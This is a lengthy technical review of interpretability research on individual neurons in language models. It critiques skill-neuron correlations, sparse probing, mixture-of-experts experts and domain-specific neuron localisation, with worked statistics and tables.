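However, recognising a type of question is easier than answering it. Questions about space contain words like "where", "right of" and "on", which requests for metaphors need not contain, and a neuron that responds to such words would have a high correlation. In the 2022 study, even a RoBERTa with random weights had a neuron that separated sports from business articles better than chance. Zhao and colleagues did not test a model with random weights.

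The paper's printed example also raises a question about the accuracy of the data. A ball is to the right of a box, the box is on a table, and GPT-4's answer puts the ball to the right of the table. This does not follow, because the ball may be on the table too. The metric still counts this question-answer pair as spatial reasoning. A stricter test would use only spatial questions and compare the neuron's activation on those Qwen answers correctly with its activation on those it gets wrong.

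### Three heuristics for inference

The second experiment uses a single task and varies the kind of sentence. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a dataset called HANS to test whether models that judge if one sentence follows from another rely on shortcuts. The dataset is built around three heuristics, each of which is often right but sometimes fails.

| Heuristic | Assumption | Heuristic is right | Heuristic is wrong |
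|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | a sentence implies any sentence made of its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | a sentence implies any unbroken run of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
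| Constituent | a sentence implies any complete grammatical part of it | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it fails, then generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. They tested four models trained on the MNLI inference data. When the heuristics were wrong, the models' accuracy was usually below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%.

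Zhao and colleagues used a metric that indicates whether a pair belongs to the lexical overlap group. The ten best neurons had correlations of at least 0.43, much lower than in the first experiment. A correlation of 0.43 explains about 18% of the variance. The best neuron's activations differed among all three groups, even though the metric does not distinguish the subsequence group from the constituent group. The researchers conclude that their method can find neurons for fine-grained linguistic skills within a single task.

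The design rules out the explanation that the correlated neurons merely encode the final answer. The correct answer is "follows" for half of the pairs in each group, so a neuron that encoded only the answer would have a correlation near zero with the metric.

It is less clear what the metric does measure. The heuristics are nested, because a complete part of a sentence is normally also an unbroken run of its words, and an unbroken run consists of words from the sentence. The lexical overlap heuristic therefore applies to every pair in HANS. McCoy and colleagues separated the groups by excluding from each one the pairs that also fell under a narrower heuristic, so the metric indicates which family of templates a pair comes from. A neuron could track this by responding to passives, to sentence length, or to words like "if" and "or", which appear in some of the constituent templates.

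The correlation also does not show that Qwen uses the heuristic. A model that used it would be more accurate on pairs where the heuristic is right than on pairs where it is wrong, but Zhao and colleagues report no accuracies. They trained the soft prompt on HANS, and McCoy and colleagues had found that training on such examples makes models less prone to these errors. The tuned Qwen may have stopped using the heuristics while some of its neurons still distinguished the sentence patterns.

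The paper also presents the correlations as evidence that skill neurons are sparse, because only a few neurons exceed 0.43. But 0.43 is defined as the score of the tenth-best neuron, so about ten neurons reach it whatever the distribution. It is better evidence that most neurons have correlations near zero, but this is still weak, because neurons unrelated to the metric would also cluster near zero, with a few in the tails.

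### Arithmetic without labels

The third experiment uses the model's own loss as the metric, so it needs no labels beyond the correct answers. The questions come from BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark whose arithmetic task covers the four basic operations, according to Google's task list. Zhao and colleagues computed the loss on the correct answer to each multiple-choice question. The correlations were the highest of the three experiments, at 0.93 or above for the ten best neurons. A correlation of 0.93 means that a single neuron's activation, measured before the model has produced any of the answer, accounts for about 86% of the variance in the loss.

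The researchers then took the neuron with the strongest correlation and read the ten questions on which its activation was lowest. All ten were multiplications, and in all of them the last digit was enough to pick out the correct option. One asks for 56510 × 52373 and offers, among others, these options:

- 16619555
- 204563610029
- 2959598230

The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of its factors. Here these are 0 and 3, and 0 × 3 = 0, so the product must end in 0. Of the three options, only 2959598230 ends in 0, and it is the correct product. Someone who knows the multiplication table can therefore answer this question about five-digit numbers without doing long multiplication.

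To check the pattern, Zhao and colleagues plotted the neuron's activations separately for questions with and without this shortcut, and the two distributions clearly differed. They describe the shortcut as previously unknown and automatically discovered, though the method selected a neuron and ten questions, and people noticed what the questions had in common. This is still an advance over the earlier studies, in which researchers could find neurons only for skills they had already labelled.

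The sign of the correlation is not reported. If it is positive, as the scoring rule makes likely, low activation goes with low loss, and the ten questions are among the easiest for the model. This would fit a shortcut that helps the model, but many other properties can make a question easy.

### How large a correlation chance produces

With so many neurons and positions, some correlations will be high by accident. Suppose that no activation has anything to do with the metric. Over N examples, each correlation then scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√N, and the probability that it exceeds a value t in size falls roughly as e^(−Nt²/2). Among M pairs of neuron and position, about M × e^(−Nt²/2) should exceed t. Setting this number to one gives the approximate size of the largest accidental correlation:

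r_max ≈ √(2 ln M / N)

The model's configuration file on Hugging Face lists 24 layers with 5,504 neurons each, or 132,096 neurons in total. With 20 positions, that gives M = 2,641,920 pairs, and the natural logarithm of M is 14.8. Two of the paper's plots give the model's size as 1.4 billion parameters instead of 1.8 billion, but a somewhat smaller model would barely change the result, since only the logarithm of M matters.

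The approximation breaks down for small samples, where it can exceed 1. Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, derived a version that remains valid:

r_max ≈ √(1 − M^(−2/(N−2)))

The table shows both for this M.

| Examples N | Simple formula | Zhang's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | above 1 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
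| 3,004 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Zhao and colleagues do not state how many validation examples they used. Solving the formula for N shows that chance could explain a correlation of 0.43 only with fewer than about 150 examples, 0.83 with fewer than about 27, and 0.93 with fewer than about 17. The available datasets are far larger. The catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, lists 15,023 arithmetic questions, including 3,004 for validation, and HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs. The number of pairs that GPT-4 wrote is unknown, but 27 would hardly be enough to plot two distributions. Accidental correlations of this simple kind are therefore unlikely to explain any of the three results.

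The calculation treats the 2.6 million pairs as independent, but they are not. A neuron probably has similar activations at neighbouring soft-prompt positions, and all neurons in a layer receive the same vector. This dependence leaves fewer separate chances to find a high correlation, so the formula, if anything, overestimates the chance value. Zhang proved that, for large M, his expression is an upper limit however the activations depend on one another, provided that the metric is normally distributed. He suggests transforming the metric if it is not. The effect of this dependence is small. If each neuron had identical activations at all 20 positions, M would fall to 132,096, and the chance value at N = 1,000 would fall only from 0.17 to 0.15.

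Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, simulated the effect of dependence with 1,000 variables. The largest accidental correlations were similar whether all the variables were independent or half of them had correlations of 0.8 with each other. They also found that accidental correlations grow quickly when researchers combine several variables, so a probe that uses many neurons needs a stricter baseline than a single neuron. They give a resampling method for estimating the chance level in a particular dataset. A simpler check would be to shuffle the metric among the examples many times and record the highest correlation each time, which preserves the dependence between neurons.

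Dependence between examples is more serious, because it makes accidental correlations larger. The 1,000 sentence pairs from one HANS template differ only in their words. If a neuron's activation depended only on the template, and did so arbitrarily, the 30,000 pairs would provide only 30 independent observations, and Zhang's formula gives 0.81 for N = 30. Real activations also vary within a template, which lowers this figure. But if differences between templates accounted for just under 30% of the neurons' variance, arbitrary responses to templates could produce a correlation of 0.43. The HANS result is therefore much weaker evidence than the number of sentence pairs suggests. Zhao and colleagues could test the result by selecting neurons on some templates and measuring the correlation on others.

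They also used the same validation set to select the neurons and to plot the activations. With thousands of independent examples, this exaggerates the separation only slightly. It also means that the ten questions that suggested the arithmetic shortcut were among those used to check it, so new questions would have been a cleaner test.

### Difficulty, multiplication and answer length

A larger sample reduces accidental correlations but does not remove confounding, where the neuron tracks another property that varies with the metric. The loss is especially prone to confounding because almost anything that makes a question easier or harder affects the loss.

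One possibility is that the neuron tracks how difficult a question is in general. The model predicts the first token of the answer at the last position of the soft prompt, and some neurons there may reflect how much more probability it assigns to one option than to the others, whatever the subject. Such a neuron would correlate with the loss on arithmetic questions, and might correlate equally well with the loss on history questions. Zhao and colleagues tested the neuron only on arithmetic.

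Extreme values could also contribute. If the activation and the loss are each 0 or 1 on eight questions, with all four combinations equally common, their correlation is zero. Adding a ninth question on which both are 10 raises it to 0.98. Losses often include a few very large values, and a rank correlation would show whether these matter here.

Another possibility is that the neuron detects multiplication itself. The paper does not specify whether the questions without the shortcut are other multiplications or include additions, subtractions and divisions. If they include other operations, a neuron that responds to the word "times" would also produce different distributions. All ten questions are multiplications, which is odd because the last digit can also identify the right option in addition and subtraction. However, a neuron that only detected multiplication would reach a correlation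 of 0.93 only if the operation explained 86% of the variance in the loss. That seems like a lot, though the operation and the size of the numbers together might come close.

If the metric is the average loss per token, as in training, long answers can have a low loss without being easy. Suppose the model gives the correct first digit a probability of 25% and then copies the remaining digits from the list of options with certainty. With one token per digit, the first digit has a loss of 1.39, which averages to 0.14 over a ten-digit answer but 0.69 over a two-digit answer. Products of large numbers, like the one in the example, would then tend to have the lowest losses.

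The shortcut may also work for many of the questions in general. The printed question has at least three wrong options. If every question had three wrong options with random last digits, the shortcut would work for 73% of questions, and it would work for all ten questions in a random sample about 4% of the time. The pattern in the ten questions is therefore some evidence for a link with the shortcut, but weaker evidence than it first appears.

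Even where the last digit identifies the answer, the model may use something else. The product of two five-digit numbers has nine or ten digits, so length alone rules out the wrong options shown in the example, which have eight and twelve. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, found that models often predict the first digit of a product correctly and confidently but fail on the last, although the last requires only a one-digit multiplication. This does not conflict with the Qwen results, because their models had to produce the digits, whereas Qwen could choose from a list. But their finding makes it plausible that a model would judge the options by their size or first digit.

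A better comparison would use only multiplications with factors of the same length, and answer options with the same length and first digit. Half of the questions would have a single option with the right last digit, and the other half would have several. If the neuron's activation still differed between the halves, the main remaining alternative explanation would be difficulty, because the shortcut may make questions easier.

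To rule that out, researchers would have to intervene on the neuron. For instance, when a question contains the shortcut, they could set the neuron's activation to its value on a similar question without the shortcut. If the model relies on the neuron to use the shortcut, its accuracy should fall to its level on questions without the shortcut, and accuracy on other questions should not change. Zhao and colleagues ran no causal test in any of the three experiments and list this among the paper's limitations. The ablations in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* have since provided causal evidence for other arithmetic neurons.

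### What "in the wild" means here

None of the text is natural input, although the paper's title describes the skill neurons as "in the wild". GPT-4 wrote the questions about space and metaphor on request, McCoy and colleagues generated HANS from 30 templates, and the arithmetic questions are benchmark items in a fixed format. Unlike in the 2022 study, each dataset mixes several skills or kinds of sentence, and the metric need not be the answer. The researchers must still choose a task, collect correct answers and train a soft prompt before looking for neurons.

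Using the loss as the metric could in principle remove most of these requirements, since every token of a web page has a loss without anyone labeling it. But the loss on a web page also depends on rare names, foreign words, the topic, and whether the passage repeats itself. The neurons with the highest correlations might track any of these, and the ten examples with the lowest activations would probably have several things in common besides a skill. Even in the arithmetic data, where all the questions follow one format and there are only four operations, it is hard to distinguish the last-digit shortcut from multiplication, answer length and general difficulty.

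## Sparse probes on ordinary text

Researchers can also look for skill neurons using ordinary text, without a soft prompt, if they can label the tokens. For example, software can mark the verbs in an encyclopedia article or recognise that a file contains Python code. Researchers then usually train a probe, a classifier that predicts the label from the model's activations. An ordinary probe uses every neuron in a layer, so its success reveals little about which neurons carry the information. To narrow them down, researchers can use a k-sparse probe, which is limited to k neurons.

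### Choosing k neurons

A linear probe for French classifies text as French if a weighted sum of a layer's activations, plus a constant, is above zero. In a k-sparse probe, at most k weights are nonzero. With k = 1, the probe is a threshold on one neuron's activation. This is close to predictivity, except that training sets the threshold.

If a probe using one neuron classifies almost as well as a probe using 64, that neuron tracks the property closely. If accuracy keeps climbing as the probe uses more neurons, the information is spread over several neurons. The network may store the property in superposition, or the property may be a collection of narrower ones. For example, a probe for "athlete" could be combining separate neurons for footballers and baseball players.

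There are far too many sets of neurons to try them all. A layer of 8,192 neurons has about 92 billion sets of three. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, compared several shortcuts. The simplest gives neuron j the score

s_j = | mean activation on positive examples − mean activation on negative examples |

and trains the probe on the k neurons with the highest scores. A slower method trains a probe on all neurons with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, and keeps the neurons with the largest weights. The slowest is a search that can prove its set of neurons is the best one.

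They measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall. Suppose 100 of 500 tokens are French, and a probe marks 90 tokens as French, 72 of them correctly. Its precision is 72/90 = 0.80, its recall is 72/100 = 0.72, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.76

F1 has no fixed chance level. A probe that labels every example positive scores 0.33 if a fifth of the examples are positive and 0.67 if half are.

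The table gives average F1 scores over all models and properties, using the best layer for each.

| How the neurons are chosen | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference in means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Weights of a penalised probe | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Search for the best set | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

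A probe on one well-chosen neuron does better than a probe on eight random ones, and adding seven more well-chosen neurons improves it by only six to nine points. Choosing neurons by their difference in means works nearly as well as the search and takes a fraction of the computation.

### Neurons for languages and document types

Gurnee and colleagues tested seven Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI had trained on the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, code and papers. The smallest has 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons, and the largest has 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons. Even the largest was less than a tenth the size of the leading models of 2023.

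They probed for over 100 properties, including languages, programming languages, parts of speech, compound words, LaTeX elements, and facts about people named in the text. The labels came from many sources, including European Parliament debates for nine languages, search patterns for fractions and capital letters, and the database Wikidata for people's sex and occupation.

These are properties of the input and not skills, though a neuron that tracks French may help the model predict French text.

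For languages, the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and probed for the passage's language. An average cannot distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns, so they then examined the activation on every token. In the smallest model, one neuron was active on French text and rarely on anything else, apart from French names and similar words in other languages. The researchers plotted this separation but didn't report the neuron's precision or recall.

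Setting this neuron's activation to zero throughout raised the model's loss on French passages by 8% on average and barely affected its loss on other languages. A loss of 3.0, for example, would rise to 3.24, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall from 5.0% to 3.9%. The neuron therefore helps the model predict French and is fairly specific to it, but the model can still predict French without it. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

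Other neurons responded to programming languages or patent documents, and may help the model interpret ambiguous tokens. For example, many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model responded to it only in Go code.

A neuron that detects the titles of scientific papers shows that precision can be much lower on ordinary text than on probing data. Its F1 on the probing data was above 0.95, which is possible only if precision and recall are both above 0.90. But when its activations on ordinary text were counted, fewer than half were on paper titles, so its precision there was below 0.50. The rest were on section titles. The probing data contained a much larger share of paper titles than ordinary text does, so false positives made up a smaller share of the neuron's activations. For example, if a neuron is active on 98% of title tokens and 1% of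 all others, its precision is 97% when a quarter of the tokens are titles, but 33% when one token in 200 is.

A neuron need not match a standard grammatical category, and its precision and recall can also suggest what it tracks instead. In the largest model, a neuron found by probing for passive verbs had high recall but low precision. It was active on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some other participles. A neuron for verbs in general had high precision but low recall, because it was inactive on passive verbs and several other verb forms.

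### Word pairs spread over several neurons

Gurnee and colleagues studied 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. For each one, they collected passages ending in the compound and others ending in a pair that shared only one of its words. In the early layers, many single neurons separated the two kinds of passage almost perfectly.

But the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases in a wider range of text. A neuron in the smallest model that responded to "prime factors" also responded to "International Coven". Reading only the strongest examples would have hidden this, because 16 of that neuron's top 20 examples in 10 billion tokens of text were fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

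A later layer can still recover the right phrase if several such neurons overlap on it. Suppose three neurons each activate at 1 on "social security" and on a hundred other phrases, but no two of them share any other phrase. Their activations add up to 3 on "social security" and at most 1 on anything else. In the 1-billion-parameter model, adding the activations of three of its neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from all other word combinations the researchers observed. This works well for phrases because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so the model never has to signal two of them at once. A text's language, by contrast, can occur together with almost any other property.

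This is good evidence that some information is spread over a few neurons. The evidence that early layers in general work this way is less direct. Neurons there tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, as the researchers' idealised model of superposition predicts. They acknowledge that the pattern could have another cause, and that their idealised model has as many neurons as features.

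A poor score at k = 1 does not establish superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for whether a person is female and whether a person is alive. A probe for "living female footballer" might need both of these neurons and a football neuron, even if each of the three represented only one feature.

### The effect of model size

On average, probes needed fewer neurons in larger models, but the trend depended on the property. Representations of programming languages and facts about people were more concentrated in larger models. Representations of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed with model size, and those of some simple text properties were most concentrated in the smallest models.

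Gurnee and colleagues suggest two opposing processes. A larger model can have neurons for rarer properties that a small model does not represent. It can also divide a broad property among narrower neurons. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and emphasis in internet text. A probe for capitals would then need more neurons in the larger model. The researchers show the trends but did not follow individual neurons as they split.

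Some properties never became concentrated in a few neurons. Probes for detecting false statements kept improving until they used about 1,024 neurons, when they reached 90% accuracy in the best layer. The researchers suspect that these probes detected how unexpected a statement was rather than whether it was false.

### Information the model can do without

Sparse probes were partly a response to Antverg and Belinkov, who had shown that a probe can be accurate even when its neurons are badly ranked. One of their probes assumed that the activations for each label followed a bell curve. On many tasks it was accurate even with neurons in random order. To find out why, Antverg and Belinkov gave words random labels and measured how well each probe learned them. The bell-curve probe learned them relatively well, so part of its accuracy came from memorising words. On other tasks the activations did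 not follow a bell curve, and the same probe did badly even with its own best ranking.

A one-neuron probe is less prone to either problem because it has only one weight and one constant. Searching for the best set of neurons goes further by choosing them according to the performance of the probe that will use them, which avoids errors from a separate ranking. The guarantee of finding the best set is limited in practice, since Gurnee and colleagues searched only among 50 preselected neurons and often reached their one-minute time limit.

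Sparse probing does much less to address Antverg and Belinkov's other objection, that a model might not use the information a probe can read. They shifted entries of top-layer vectors to swap Spanish singular and plural. Shifting the 80 entries with the largest differences in means made the model predict the right word in the wrong form 40% of the time. The bell-curve probe's ranking reached only 16%, with 140 entries, although it was generally the best ranking for reading information out of small sets. The better result for the difference in means is mildly encouraging, since sparse probing also uses it as a selection rule that takes little compute, but the test did not involve feed-forward neurons.

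Gurnee and colleagues had the same problem with facts. They found neurons that tracked people's sex and occupation and whether they were alive, but ablating single neurons had very little effect when the model had to state these facts. This may be because an earlier layer had already retrieved the fact, or because other neurons also carry it. A sparse probe tends to miss these other neurons, because a neuron that repeats information the probe already has doesn't improve the probe's score.

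### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest current models have a different kind of feed-forward layer, with many smaller networks called experts. For each token, a router picks a few experts and leaves the others inactive. The layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is the weight the router gives it, which is zero for inactive experts. Models without experts are called dense. An expert's neurons work like those in a dense layer, but only on the tokens the router sends them.

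In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026) used sparse probes to compare six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones. Where possible, they compared models that use a similar number of parameters per token. They probed for 58 properties, including parts of speech, LaTeX elements, code constructs and simple features such as capital letters. For each property, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which had the property. They trained probes on 1 to 64 neurons in every layer of the dense models and every expert of the mixture-of-experts models, and reported the best result for each property.

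The experts' neurons scored higher in all four categories, and the gap was widest at k = 1. Herbst and colleagues show the size of the gap only in plots. Both kinds of model have average scores between roughly 0.80 and 1.00, so the average gap cannot be much more than 0.2. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, also scored higher than a dense model from the same family that uses all 7 billion. Models that activate a smaller share of their experts scored higher still. In April 2026, the researchers called the cleaner neurons a direct result of this sparsity. In the version published later that year, they say more cautiously that sparsity explains the difference better than total parameter count alone.

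The comparison may favour the experts, because a probe in an expert uses only the tokens routed there. Suppose an expert receives 300 of the 2,500 nouns in the sample and 100 of the 2,500 other tokens. A probe that labels every token a noun would have an F1 of 0.86 on the expert's tokens, compared with 0.67 on the full sample. The researchers describe no step to rebalance the nouns and other tokens within each expert. Even a neuron that identified those 300 nouns perfectly would detect only 12% of the nouns in the sample.

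The number of probes also differs greatly, as follows from the sizes of the models:

| Model | Type | Probes to choose from | Average tokens per probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | dense | 16 | 5,000 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 experts active | 1,024 | 625 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 experts active | 256 | 1,250 |
| Qwen3-4B | dense | 36 | 5,000 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 experts active | 6,144 | 313 |

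The test set was a quarter of the tokens, or about 78 per expert in the larger Qwen model. If every probe had a true accuracy of 90%, the best of 6,144 probes would probably get all 78 test tokens right by luck, while the best of 36 dense probes, with 1,250 test tokens each, would reach only about 92%. Real probes differ in quality, so the effect of luck should be smaller. But it would grow as routing becomes sparser, which is the trend Herbst and colleagues found. They could rule out luck as the cause by choosing each expert on one set of tokens and testing it on another, with equal shares of positive and negative examples in both.

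A neuron can score high at k = 1 and still have more than one function. The neurons for "social security", for example, separated their probing data almost perfectly but also responded to many other phrases. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), however, reports that most neurons are easy to describe in a language model trained with feed-forward layers that keep only the largest activations at each token.

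### The expert as the unit

Herbst and colleagues propose studying whole experts instead of individual neurons. If an expert's neurons mostly respond to one thing each, and the router sends it only related tokens, its combined output may have a purpose that can be described. This approach also leaves far fewer parts to study, since OLMoE has about a million neurons but only 1,024 experts. They had a language model describe hundreds of experts from the texts that produced their largest outputs. With most of these descriptions, another model could recognise new examples with F1 scores above 0.8.

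To check the descriptions, the researchers took 30 OLMoE experts and had a model write 20 test sentences for each. For example, in a sentence containing "the elephant in the room", the expert should respond at "the" and make "room" more likely. They ranked the experts in the layer by their direct contribution to the target word. In most cases, the expected expert was among the top eight. The router left an expert inactive 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts.

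These figures are less impressive than they look because the router activates only 8 of 64 experts. An average expert is therefore inactive on 87.5% of tokens, and being in the top eight means little more than being active. The test shows that a description helps predict when the router will choose an expert, since an expert would be active only 12.5% of the time by chance. But the researchers ablated no experts, so they did not test whether the model depends on them.

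They also argue that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than cover broad topics such as biology. They grouped the model's vocabulary into clusters and measured how far the words an expert promotes differ from the layer's average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the bracket expert, the score rose from 0.05 with 10 broad clusters to 0.35 with 5,000 fine ones. For an expert on role-playing games, it rose from 0.11 to 0.42. But merging fine clusters into broad ones can never raise this score, so some increase is expected for any expert. The role-playing expert also looks more like a specialist in a narrow topic than in a task, yet its scores rise in the same way. Ablating the bracket expert would be more informative, since a model that relied on it to close brackets should start leaving them open but keep its other abilities.

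## Whether different skills use different neurons

To test whether skills have their own neurons, researchers select neurons for several skills, compare the selections, and ablate each skill's neurons while the model performs the other skills. Song and colleagues made an early attempt in 2024. Ji, Chen and colleagues cite that work in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) as evidence that intervening on a task's neurons mainly affects that task, but they also found a tiny set of neurons without which a model can do nothing. A larger study from August 2026 found mostly separate neurons for language and three kinds of reasoning. Whether these results conflict depends on what each group counts as a neuron and what it compares.

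### The localizer contrast

Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain with a localizer, a short experiment that compares brain activity while the person reads ordinary sentences and while they read strings of non-words. The language areas are those that respond more strongly to the sentences. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same kind of material, 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words.

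Their units are not feed-forward neurons. They are the entries of the last token's vector after each layer of the transformer. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per vector has 131,072 such units. For each unit, the researchers computed Welch's t, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error:

t = (mean on sentences − mean on non-words) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations in the two conditions. If a unit averages 0.9 on sentences and 0.4 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both, t is about 11. The units with the highest t form the model's "language network".

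Ablating the top 1% of these units left the models unable to write coherently. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral 7B mostly repeated the word "fool", but it still continued the sentence correctly when random units were ablated instead. Across ten models, ablating 0.125% of the units greatly lowered scores on tests of grammar and language understanding, while ablating the same number of random units made little difference. The language units also responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences, as the brain's language areas do.

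The results for reasoning were mixed. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by contrasting hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. They looked for social inference units by contrasting stories about people's false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs or maps. Ablating the top 1% of units had the expected effect on mathematics in only three of ten models, and on questions about beliefs in four of ten. One possible reason is that the social localizer has only ten stories per condition. Even if no unit distinguished the two kinds of story, about 1% of units would have a t-statistic above 2.55 by chance, so the top 1% could consist largely of units that scored high by chance. The models were also fairly small, with at most 13 billion parameters.

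Even the clear result for language shows only that the language units are necessary, not that they are specific to language. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without these units cannot understand a question, so it fails every task given in words. Comparing sentences with gibberish identifies whatever units the model needs to process text at all. Separating grammar from reasoning requires a finer comparison, in which both inputs are sensible text.

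### Attribution patching on one pair

Attribution patching, the form of attribution for minimal pairs, provides such a contrast. It estimates the effect of giving a neuron the activation it has on the other version of a problem. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, by four researchers at MIT, uses it to score every feed-forward neuron. One of the paper's examples is "The keys on the table", which calls for "are", and "The key on the table", which calls for "is". The score of a neuron with activation a is

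score = (a on the original − a on the alternative) × ∂L/∂a

L is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Logits are the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities, and raising L by 1 multiplies the odds of "are" against "is" by about 2.7. Three invented neurons show how the two factors work together:

| Neuron | Activation after "The keys on the table" | Activation after "The key on the table" | Gradient of L | Score |
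|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| C | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.40 | 0 |

Neuron A distinguishes plural from singular and affects the verb. Neuron B makes the same distinction, but the later layers hardly use it for this choice. Neuron C scores zero because its activation is the same in both sentences. But by the same linear estimate, setting neuron C to zero would lower L by 2.4, more than setting neuron A to zero would. A high score therefore means that a neuron's activation differs between the two versions and that this difference affects the answer. A neuron that the model relies on equally for both versions scores zero.

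The researchers compute each neuron's score at the last token before the answer and sum it over all pairs in a task. They keep only neurons with positive scores, which support the correct answer, and select the highest-scoring 0.1%. This gives between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

The study covers six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Its 46 tasks belong to four domains, each of which corresponds to a known network in the human brain:

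- Language (8 tasks) includes verb agreement, choosing between "herself" and "himself", and forming plurals of invented words.
- Formal reasoning (20 tasks) consists of arithmetic, logic, and short programs whose output the model must predict.
- Physical reasoning (9 tasks) includes whether an object floats or sinks and whether a pile is stable.
- Social reasoning (9 tasks) includes what a person feels, believes or wants, and whether an action is appropriate.

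The researchers used a task only if a model answered both versions correctly on at least 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. They discarded the pairs that the model got wrong. They acknowledge that many of these tasks have never been tested on people in a brain scanner. The assignment of tasks to brain networks is therefore partly a hypothesis, as is the paper's claim that the models' organisation mirrors the brain's.

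To compare two tasks, the researchers divide the number of neurons on both lists by the number on either list. This ratio, the Jaccard index, averaged 12.9% for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. With 1,311 neurons on each list, these averages correspond to about 300 and about 76 shared neurons, respectively. Two random lists would share one or two.

By these numbers, the neurons for different skills are only partly separate. Tasks from different domains share far fewer neurons than tasks from the same domain, but nearly sixty times as many as expected by chance. Even two tasks from the same domain differ in more than three quarters of their neurons.

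Formal reasoning has a large influence on the averages because it supplies 190 of the 290 pairs of tasks within a domain. If each domain counted equally, the average overlap within domains would be about 11%. Some tasks are also closely related. Eight of the formal tasks involve the same four arithmetic operations in digits or in words, and five of the eight language tasks depend on singular and plural. High overlap between such tasks is good evidence that the method works, since "132 − 129" and the same subtraction in words should involve similar neurons, but it is weaker evidence that a whole domain has its own neurons.

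The researchers also had a clustering algorithm group the tasks by their overlaps, without telling it the domains. Its groups matched the domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where identical groupings score 1 and random ones score about 0. Because the researchers set the number of groups to four in advance, this shows that the best four groups largely match the domains, but not that the tasks naturally fall into four groups.

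The neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the same middle and late layers. Only the language neurons are also common in the early layers, which would be consistent with the model parsing a sentence before reasoning about its content.

### Ablating one task's neurons during another task

Overlap is only indirect evidence, so the MIT researchers also changed the neurons' activations. For example, to test whether predicting a program's output depends on the neurons selected for addition, they run the model on a program but give those neurons the activations they have on the alternative version of that program, which has a different output. If accuracy falls, the addition neurons help carry the information that distinguishes the two programs. The researchers did this for all 2,070 combinations of a source task (here, addition) and a different target task (here, predicting the output).

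Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The table lists the overlaps (in per cent) and losses (in percentage points) for each domain.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on its own tasks from its own neurons | Loss on other tasks from its neurons | Loss on its tasks from other domains' neurons |
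|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language is the most clearly separate domain. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where disabling the domain's own neurons lowered the score by only 7.9 points, and the difference from disabling other domains' neurons was not statistically significant. Formal reasoning again dominates the average loss within domains, which would be about 19 points if the domains were weighted equally. All six models still show the same overall pattern.

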